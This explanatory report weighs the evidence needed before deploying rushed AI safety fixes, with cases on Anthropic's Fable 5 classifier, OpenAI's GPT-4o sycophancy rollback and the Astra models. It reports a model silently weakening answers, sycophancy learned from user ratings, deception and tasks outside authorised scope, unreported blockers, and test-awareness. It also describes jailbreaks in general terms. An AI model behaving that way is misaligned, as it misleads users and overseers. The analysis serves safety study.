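# How much evidence a rushed AI safety fix needs before deployment

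## What is a rushed safety fix, and what can go wrong with one?

An AI safety fix is a developer's change to an AI system already in public use, made to stop a known jailbreak or harmful behaviour. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to ship fixes regularly because people keep finding jailbreaks after release. A fix is rushed when it ships before the developer's usual testing is complete.

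In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chat assistant with thirty million users. On a Tuesday morning, a researcher reports that the assistant will write working instructions for making a toxic gas from supermarket products if it is asked to fill in a safety-inspection form for an imaginary factory, although it refuses direct requests. By noon, someone has posted the form on a public forum. By three o'clock, an engineer has a candidate fix that stops the reported prompt. The usual tests take nine days. The company can release the fix that afternoon, knowing almost nothing about its other effects, or test it first while anyone who has seen the forum can use the form.

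### The layers of a deployed system

An AI assistant is made up of several pieces of software. The main one is the trained model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. It is trained in part to refuse harmful requests. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Account and access controls determine who may use the model, how often and with which tools.

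Developers describe their own systems in much the same terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which xAI, the maker of the Grok models, lists safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters among its safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections around its Claude models, adds offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks without having to work in real time.

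Developers stack these layers because each one misses some harmful requests. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, illustrates them as slices of Swiss cheese, where the next slice may block a request that gets through a hole in the last. It also cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer defeated several layers together.

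In the invented case, the factory form got past every layer of protection. Safety training had covered direct questions about toxic gas but not inspection forms, the system prompt didn't mention the subject, the classifier labeled the exchange as workplace safety, and the account was ordinary. The company could put its fix in any of these layers. Which one it chooses largely determines how soon the fix takes effect, whom it affects and whether anyone can reverse it.

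### The kinds of fix

The timings for classifiers in the table below are Anthropic's. The others are rough estimates from how each mechanism works.

| Fix | How fast it can ship | How widely it acts | How easily the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Minutes to hours | Conversations that begin with that prompt | Easily: restore the old text |
| New or retrained classifier | Hours to build and evaluate, sometimes days to deploy | All traffic that the classifier screens | Easily: reload the old classifier |
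| Further training | Usually days or longer | Everything the model does, in every product | With difficulty: return to the old weights and lose any later changes |
| Rollback | Minutes to hours, if the old version is still available | Everyone on the newer version | Easily: move users forward again |
| Feature restriction | Minutes to hours | One feature or one group of users | Easily: switch the feature back on |
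| Full suspension | Minutes | Everyone | Easily for the service, less so for people who depended on it |

A system prompt edit is quick because the prompt is only text. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, examined 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed, and concluded that they resemble configuration files more than statements of values. An edit may not reach every product that uses the model. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in the Claude apps do not apply to the API, the interface other businesses use to build on the model. If the invented company works the same way, a new sentence about chemical instructions in forms would protect users of its app but would not change its business customers' products. System prompts can also be so long that nobody can tell by reading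 them how one more instruction will interact with all the others. Five leaked Claude prompts in the study by Patsakis and colleagues averaged about 20,000 words.

Anthropic reports that it can retrain a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, with further delays, sometimes of days, before the new version reaches production. Its response plan says that such adjustments often take one to ten days, and a new kind of defence weeks to months. Deployment may therefore take longer than the first round of testing, and a developer can keep testing during that wait without delaying the fix.

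Some designs are simpler to set up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Prompted classifiers are ordinary language models instructed to say whether a text is harmful. Linear probes detect warning patterns in the main model's internal computations. Probes take little compute and are quick to retrain, but they generally need retraining for each new version of the model. A developer can also keep its existing classifier and change which requests it blocks. Anthropic, writing in 2026 about its cybersecurity classifiers, uses the term "safety margin" for the band of harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution. A wider margin stops more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate work.

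Further training changes the weights, for instance by giving the model examples of the attack paired with the refusal it should have produced. The change applies wherever the model is used, including in products that a prompt edit misses. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) says that major model releases are infrequent and costly, so users spend long periods on versions with known gaps. It proposes a "policy patch", a small block of learned numbers placed before the model's input. Activation steering, a related technique, adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal computations as it runs. Both leave the weights unchanged, and a developer can remove them.

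Rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the flaw, and a jailbreak that exploits something general about how models read instructions may work on both versions. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, covers this case by allowing developers to withdraw earlier versions too. It also lists many narrower restrictions, such as banning accounts, capping the number of prompts in a given period, limiting the tools a model can use, and stopping customers from training their own variants. The invented company might switch off form-filling, which would inconvenience only the people who use it, such as those completing tax returns. Full suspension immediately ends the harm through the company's service, but every customer loses access. *Deployment Corrections* warns that in some industries this could lead to loss of life or serious economic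 damage. In one of its scenarios, the developer caps prompts but exempts safety-critical customers it has approved in advance. In another, the developer withdraws its model altogether, after considering an exception for approved customers and deciding against it.

A developer can combine these measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates containing an incident from the longer-term work on its root causes. The invented company could switch off form-filling on Tuesday afternoon, retrain its classifier overnight and wait until the next model to change the weights. It would need to know much less before switching off form-filling than before changing the weights.

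### The two errors

The company can go wrong by releasing a bad fix or by delaying a good one. A bad fix can leave people unprotected or block their harmless requests. While a good fix is delayed, people can still be harmed through the jailbreak. More testing makes a bad release less likely but lengthens the delay, so the company can't eliminate both risks. Which risk matters more depends on how severe the jailbreak is.

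The harm from a bad fix is easier for a company to see than the harm from a delay. If a fix blocks ordinary customers, the company will hear from them by Wednesday. If it holds back a good fix for a week, it may never learn who used the form in that week. This difference encourages the company to wait. Publicity can have the opposite effect, because once newspapers have the story, announcing a fix brings relief whether or not the fix works.

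Developers already plan for some delay. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its weapons safeguards to be available on about 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. It accepted this risk partly because it assumed an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The factory form gives a complete answer at once, so each day of exposure would matter more. Anthropic set no precise numerical target for how robust its safeguards must be because, it said, real-world statistics cannot yet support one.

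### Four ways a fix fails

A fix may not work at all, work only on the reported example, block harmless use, or cause a new harm. One fix can do several of these at once.

A fix can fail outright without the developer noticing, even though they can retry the offending prompt. The model may answer the same prompt differently from one try to the next, and a fix can visibly change its behaviour without changing the behaviour that matters. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a prompt that primes a model to refuse. The prompt blocked no harmful attempts. With it, the model refused 39 of 100 harmless requests written to match the harmful ones, against 8 with no defence, and 86% of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal. A team that noticed only that the model refused more often could have thought the fix had worked.

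A fix that works only on the reported example is harder to spot, because it passes the obvious test. The invented company's engineer may have taught the classifier to recognise one form of the attack, which then works again in Portuguese or when presented as an audit of a school laboratory. Ordinary software has the same problem. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) set one AI agent to repair known vulnerabilities in 101 cases and another to attack each repair. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different working exploit of the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original. Official patches left gaps too. Software projects later closed fourteen of those the researchers had confirmed, some of them years after the original fix and one after nine and a half years. The 41% is not an estimate for language models. Jailbreaks are, if anything, harder to fix, because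 they can't be traced to a faulty line of code as software flaws often can.

Developers can make a fix cover more attacks by first generating variations on the known example. Anthropic tested this with some 16,000 prompts that outside testers had produced while attacking its safeguards. It had language models write variations on jailbreaks from the earlier half, then trained a classifier on those variations. On the later half, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Both halves came from the same body of testing, so the result is weaker evidence about new methods of attack, and Anthropic expects some attacks to get around such defences entirely.

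The opposite fault is blocking harmless requests. This tends to happen with requests that resemble the reported attack, which general tests seldom include. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested for this by pairing each successful jailbreak with 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours that shared its structure or alarming words. They then tried four activation steering methods as repairs. The repaired models could refuse many of the harmless neighbours even when their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Anthropic's retrained classifier had a milder form of the fault. It wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a long run of patches can leave a model refusing legitimate medical questions. For the invented company, the harmless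 neighbours would be requests from real safety inspectors and from parents asking which cleaning products they must never mix.

If those parents get no answer, the fix has itself become dangerous. A fix can also cause new harms much further from the original problem, especially when it involves more training. *SafeTune* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning, a short course of extra training, made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests even though the training data contained no harmful examples. The International AI Safety Report describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. It also warns that a model corrected for what it writes in its step-by-step reasoning may learn to hide the suspicious steps and still produce the bad output.

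A developer who tests only for what it expects will miss such effects. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared models' free-form answers before and after a change. They had another model propose differences, then checked these on fresh prompts. Knowledge editing, a narrow kind of change, produced statistically confirmed differences in about 41 of 135 groups of prompts. Not every difference is harmful, but the count shows how far the effects of a narrow change can spread.

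### Reversibility and the removal of capabilities

If the company can withdraw a fix within minutes, a mistaken release does harm only until somebody notices. A reversible fix can therefore reasonably ship on less evidence than a permanent one, which is a reason to prefer a classifier or a prompt edit over new weights in the first few hours. This holds only if someone is watching closely enough to see the failure, and withdrawing the fix may reopen the jailbreak. Further training is harder to reverse because later updates build on the altered weights, so a developer that reverts to the old weights after a month also loses that month's other work.

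Switching a fix on or off cannot undo some effects. Anyone who has already copied the instructions for the gas still has them, which is a reason not to delay a fix. There is also reason not to rush, since a clinic that lost its assistant for a day during a suspension cannot get that day back.

Most fixes change what a system does and leave the model's knowledge in place. The Frontier Model Forum says that current safety training modifies surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities. The relevant evidence for such a fix comes from people trying to get the harmful answer with the access that real users have. A developer that says it has removed a capability is making the stronger claim that the answer is no longer in the model, and refusals are poor evidence for that. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that unlearning, which is training meant to delete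 specific knowledge, can remove a visible behaviour while traces survive rewording or later fine-tuning. According to the International AI Safety Report, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

Whether suppressing a capability is as good as deleting it depends on who can alter the model. *Deployment Corrections* says that steering a model away from dangerous outputs does not delete the capability, but it groups steering with deletion where the capability is in effect gone for users. That is defensible if the model stays on the developer's own servers and customers cannot fine-tune it, but not if anyone can download the weights. In that case, the developer has to try to bring the capability back, by retraining the model on small sets of examples and by supplying the missing facts in the prompt. The developer also has to test related knowledge, since a model that has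 lost the chemistry of toxic gases may no longer be able to tell a parent what to do about toxic fumes.

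## What evidence supported the fix to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026?

In June 2026, Anthropic retrained a safety classifier for its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, while a US government order kept the model offline. The company said the new classifier blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and released no other measurement of its performance. Much more is public about the tests before launch and the dispute over whether the jailbreak mattered.

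### The launch on June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which shares the same trained model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that kept users from abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for them. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that these "fallbacks" occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

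The classifiers had to block a strong ability to write exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the collection of test results for both models, reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%) on a component of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8% of attempts.

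Before launch, Anthropic invited people to try to break the cybersecurity safeguards. In a public competition, they made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar protection and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns on a task and start again when blocked. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

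Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long attack. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

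### The Amazon report and the order of June 12

The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension was narrower. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

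The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he had noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger without giving the evidence for it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards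 and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. S&P Global's account of the hearing (2026) gives no details of what anyone had tested.

### Was the fix urgent?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration was surprised that Anthropic "hasn't wanted to cooperate with a reasonable safety request" (Reece, 2026). Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported another possible motive. A source said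 the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It disagreed that such a finding should force the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company did not say whether officials had asked for a fix or how it had answered.

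The timing may explain part of the disagreement. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic on the Friday. If that was the first contact, the company had hours at most before the order arrived. Anthropic can retrain a classifier in that time, but its response plan allowed days for such an adjustment, so a fix that afternoon would have been rushed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes the order as coming when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak", which is a milder charge than refusing to fix it.

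Anthropic later published a comparison with other models to support its view of the severity. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who runs Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after reading the report, which Anthropic had sent her. She said that the company was not paying her. In a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) reproduces, she called the behaviour "the model working as intended" for defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

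This is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what a persistent attacker could have extracted from Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by those outputs, but Sacks focused on what people could do once they had bypassed the classifiers. He argued that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, and the Firefox results show how much ability the classifiers were holding back.

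An experiment could narrow that gap. CNAS recommends that the government reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, then try the jailbreak on other companies' models. Anthropic published results from other models but none for variants on Fable 5, which would have been a more direct test of Sacks's fear.

### What Anthropic published about the new classifier

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that the Amazon researchers had described. The usual reason to hurry was gone because nobody could use the jailbreak while Fable 5 was offline, though each extra day of testing kept customers from using the model. Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready or how much of the suspension it spent on testing, so it is unclear whether this fix was rushed.

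The standard the fix had to meet is also unclear. *Trump administration demands Anthropic fix jailbreak vulnerabilities in Claude Fable 5* (Lowell) summarises WIRED's reporting that officials wanted the jailbreak problem fixed before any rerelease, while security experts said that no one could prevent jailbreaks completely. Willison (2026) quotes an Axios passage in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that it might come down to an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel safe. Neither report mentions a block rate or a set of tests that would have been enough.

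Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The model with fewer safeguards returned first because the government could control who used it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1. DW reports that in his letter he tied the decision to three promises from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing the controls. The promises concern future conduct, and a company could keep all three even if its classifier worked poorly.

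The table compares the evidence Anthropic published for the new classifier with what it had published three weeks earlier for the cybersecurity safeguards at launch.

| Evidence | Launch safeguards, June 9 | New classifier, June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | About 100,000 in the public competition, mostly a test of similar safeguards on Opus 4.8; 2,000 in the private one | None given |
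| Known attacks | No harmful answers to single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| New or varied attacks | Automated attacker completed 5% of short tasks; outside testers found partial jailbreaks | None given |
| Harmless requests | Fallbacks of all kinds in under 5% of sessions | More false positives in routine coding and debugging; no rate |
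| Outside testers | Several, with their findings and some of their methods | CAISI, with a one-line verdict |

Anthropic did not fill these gaps in its longer post about its cyber safeguards, published after the relaunch. A figure of 99% from a hundred attempts is much less certain than the same figure from ten thousand. It is also unclear what counted as a "case". Anthropic might have repeated the Amazon prompts many times, or applied the technique to hundreds of different programs, and the second would be far stronger evidence. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker, but it did not describe how it had judged that.

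The lack of published results on variants of the reported jailbreak is the larger gap, because a fix may work only on the reported example. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report included a test of a retrained classifier on other jailbreaks, and the company may well have run a similar test for Fable 5 without publishing it.

CAISI's testing is hard to weigh as evidence for the fix. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". An independent tester with government access is more credible than the company itself, but the public has this verdict only through Anthropic, without numbers. The verdict also covers the old safeguards, which the Amazon technique had already got past, so it does not show how much the fix improved on them.

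When the new classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 receives it instead. But in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If that comparison was right, an attacker using the Amazon technique could be blocked from Fable 5 and still get an equivalent answer from Opus 4.8. The classifier could then block 99% of attempts and prevent almost no harm. A block rate is a surrogate measure, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, and here it may have had little to do with how much harm the fix prevented.

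Anthropic's view of the severity implied that the fix had little benefit, so the most important evidence would have been how much it hindered ordinary programmers. The government thought the danger lay in what the technique might make possible next, which would have made the fix's results on variants of the technique most important. Anthropic published neither figure.

### Shipping with a safety margin

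The rise in false positives followed from a choice Anthropic made before launch. A precise classifier takes a long time to build because it has to learn to distinguish requests that look almost alike. A company can release sooner if it accepts an imprecise classifier and sets it to block more.

Requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and an imprecise classifier misjudges where some of them fall. If Anthropic starts blocking at the point where harm begins, harmful requests that the classifier has rated as harmless will get through. Starting well inside the harmless range catches most of these, but also blocks many harmless requests. This extra range is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company can shrink it as the classifier gets better at telling requests apart.

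A classifier with a wide safety margin blocks some requests that Anthropic would allow if the classifier could recognise them reliably. Some jailbreaks unlock only these requests, and Anthropic classes the Amazon technique as one of these minor jailbreaks. The wider the margin, the more such jailbreaks people will find, so a report that someone has "bypassed the safeguards" becomes weaker evidence of danger. This is a reason to establish what a jailbreak unlocks before choosing a fix. Anthropic proposed a severity scale for this purpose soon afterwards.

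The margin mainly burdens users with harmless requests. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity uses sorted by risk. It lists debugging and repairing simple flaws as benign uses, which the classifiers are not meant to block. These are close to the routine tasks on which the new classifier raised more false alarms. The effect of a false alarm depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers the user instead. For businesses that build on the API, the request is blocked unless they have set up a fallback.

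### The biology update of August 7

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin in biology, blocking almost all questions on the subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* uses the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were in launch week. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

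The case for overblocking was stronger here than for the Amazon jailbreak. Weak models could reproduce the Amazon results, but Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. When the biology classifier overblocks, a student asking about proteins gets a plainer answer from an older model, which is a small loss by comparison.

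To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the rules that tell the classifier which content to block and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic released the update on August 7, 59 days after launch, though Fable 5 had been offline for about 19 of those days. In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which was Opus 5 by the time of the update.

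If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, the 85% also means that the margin accounted for about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks under the old one, stopping requests that Anthropic is now content to allow. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate of missed requests for either version. Missed harmful requests are the main risk when a company loosens a safeguard, so outsiders would most want to see that rate. Nothing forced Anthropic to hurry this change, since the broad classifier was still in place while it worked on the new one.

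### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic had tried a different shortcut with another launch safeguard and abandoned it within two days. This safeguard covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, because Anthropic worried about helping other developers create equally risky models without equal protection. Fable 5 deliberately weakened its answers to these requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and users had no way of knowing that their answers had been weakened.

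Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers found the paragraph within hours of the launch and objected fiercely. One critic called the safeguard "secret sabotage". By the end of the next day, June 10, Anthropic had announced that it would make the safeguard visible, and on June 11 it recorded the change in the system card's list of revisions. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

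Anthropic explained its reasoning in a post from its developer account, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard by watching which requests it blocks, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic "ship quickly with very few false positives". The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

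The argument makes sense as engineering, because a hidden safeguard gives attackers less to learn from and so needs less of a margin. But hiding it also deprives the developer and everyone else of evidence. Customers who see a notice can complain that their request was harmless, while those who get a weakened answer without one will probably conclude that the model is bad at the task, and may rely on the answer anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03%, or find out how many of the affected requests came from people doing ordinary research. A spokesperson told Goldman that with a visible safeguard, users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

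## How did rushed fixes at OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft turn out?

Companies have usually shipped a first fix within hours or days of a public outcry, and most of these fixes stopped the behaviour people were complaining about. Some left the same behaviour possible by another route, and one of xAI's problems came back in a new form within about a week. In the best-documented case, OpenAI had plenty of evidence before it released the faulty version, but none of it measured the fault.

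### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

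The update was a routine improvement, and the rushed fixes came afterwards. But OpenAI described in unusual detail how it decided to release the update, and a developer weighing a fix faces the same kind of decision.

OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It had also run safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. Experienced staff had talked to the model, a step the company calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The offline evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that it felt slightly off.

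OpenAI trusted its favourable measurements over its testers' doubts, partly because the doubts were vague. It later called this decision "the wrong call". People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no tester named it during the hands-on checks, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance on its models, but that work was not yet part of the release process, so the company had no sycophancy score to weigh against the good results. Its rules also did not treat a model's personality as a reason to stop a launch.

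The way OpenAI trained the update made the A/B test less informative than it looked. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted these ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users would tend to do well on it. Running the test on ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely but still missed the problem.

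Testing changes separately can also miss problems they cause together, which is a risk for any developer that ships fixes one on top of another. OpenAI had tested the parts of the update separately, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent information, and each had looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

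### The prompt edit and the rollback

OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it replaced a system prompt instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes the prompt edit as a temporary fix until the model changed.

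OpenAI had far more evidence for the rollback than for the prompt edit. It can have had only hours to test the new prompt, and it gave no measurement of how much the edit helped. The same hundreds of millions of people had been using the earlier version until that week, which provided more evidence than any test before release could. If the earlier version lacks the fault, a rollback may be the best-tested fix a developer has, even when it is rushed.

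That evidence was limited, because it showed only that the earlier version had not caused a comparable outcry. In August 2025, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. He had been using GPT-4o and died on April 11, two weeks before the sycophantic update. OpenAI denied responsibility. If the allegation is right, GPT-4o could already do serious harm before the update, and the rollback did not remove that danger.

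OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over problems with deception, reliability, personality and similar behaviour, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

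This makes it easier to stop a release, but it will also stop some good ones. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble. If that happens often, blocking a release over every such doubt would delay urgent fixes too. A developer in a hurry could respond to the doubt with one more short test. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could have spent an afternoon asking the old and new versions to assess bad business plans and rash decisions, then compared their answers. That might have given it a measurement of what its testers had only vaguely sensed.

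### Two decisions on Astra, autumn 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI was collecting much more evidence about behaviour before a release. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and new attacks by automated systems. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also trained Astra so that the company could make it refuse more often for users flagged as potentially high-risk, so any extra overblocking affects only a small group.

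Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites *The New York Times* as reporting that it did so because the model did not meet safety standards. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

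OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was easier than its decision to release the GPT-4o update in April 2025. The GPT-4o tests had come out well and only the testers' impressions counted against the update, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on the alignment tests themselves. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would keep its promise to stop a launch over impressions alone. Waiting also had few drawbacks, because nobody outside the company was relying on GPT-6.1 Astra and holding it back left no jailbreak open.

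OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a fault it knew about. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. A programmer who asked it to repair some software and run the tests might get a confident report that didn't mention that a missing file had stopped the tests from running. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that instructions added in Codex had substantially reduced the omissions.

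The reports don't give the score GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed for release, so outsiders can only guess why one model shipped and the other did not. One plausible reason is that an added instruction works better for one fault than the other. Listing whatever got in its way is a simple thing to ask of a model, and OpenAI could measure whether it complied. An added instruction is a weak remedy for a model that strays outside its authorised tasks, because that model is already failing to follow instructions.

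Like a prompt edit in a company's own app, the Codex fix does not reach other companies' products built on the model. The measured improvement may also be larger than the real one, because the model may report obstacles more faithfully when it recognises that it is being tested. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI could check whether the improvement holds in real use by comparing the model's reports with the logs of real Codex sessions, which record missing files and failed commands.

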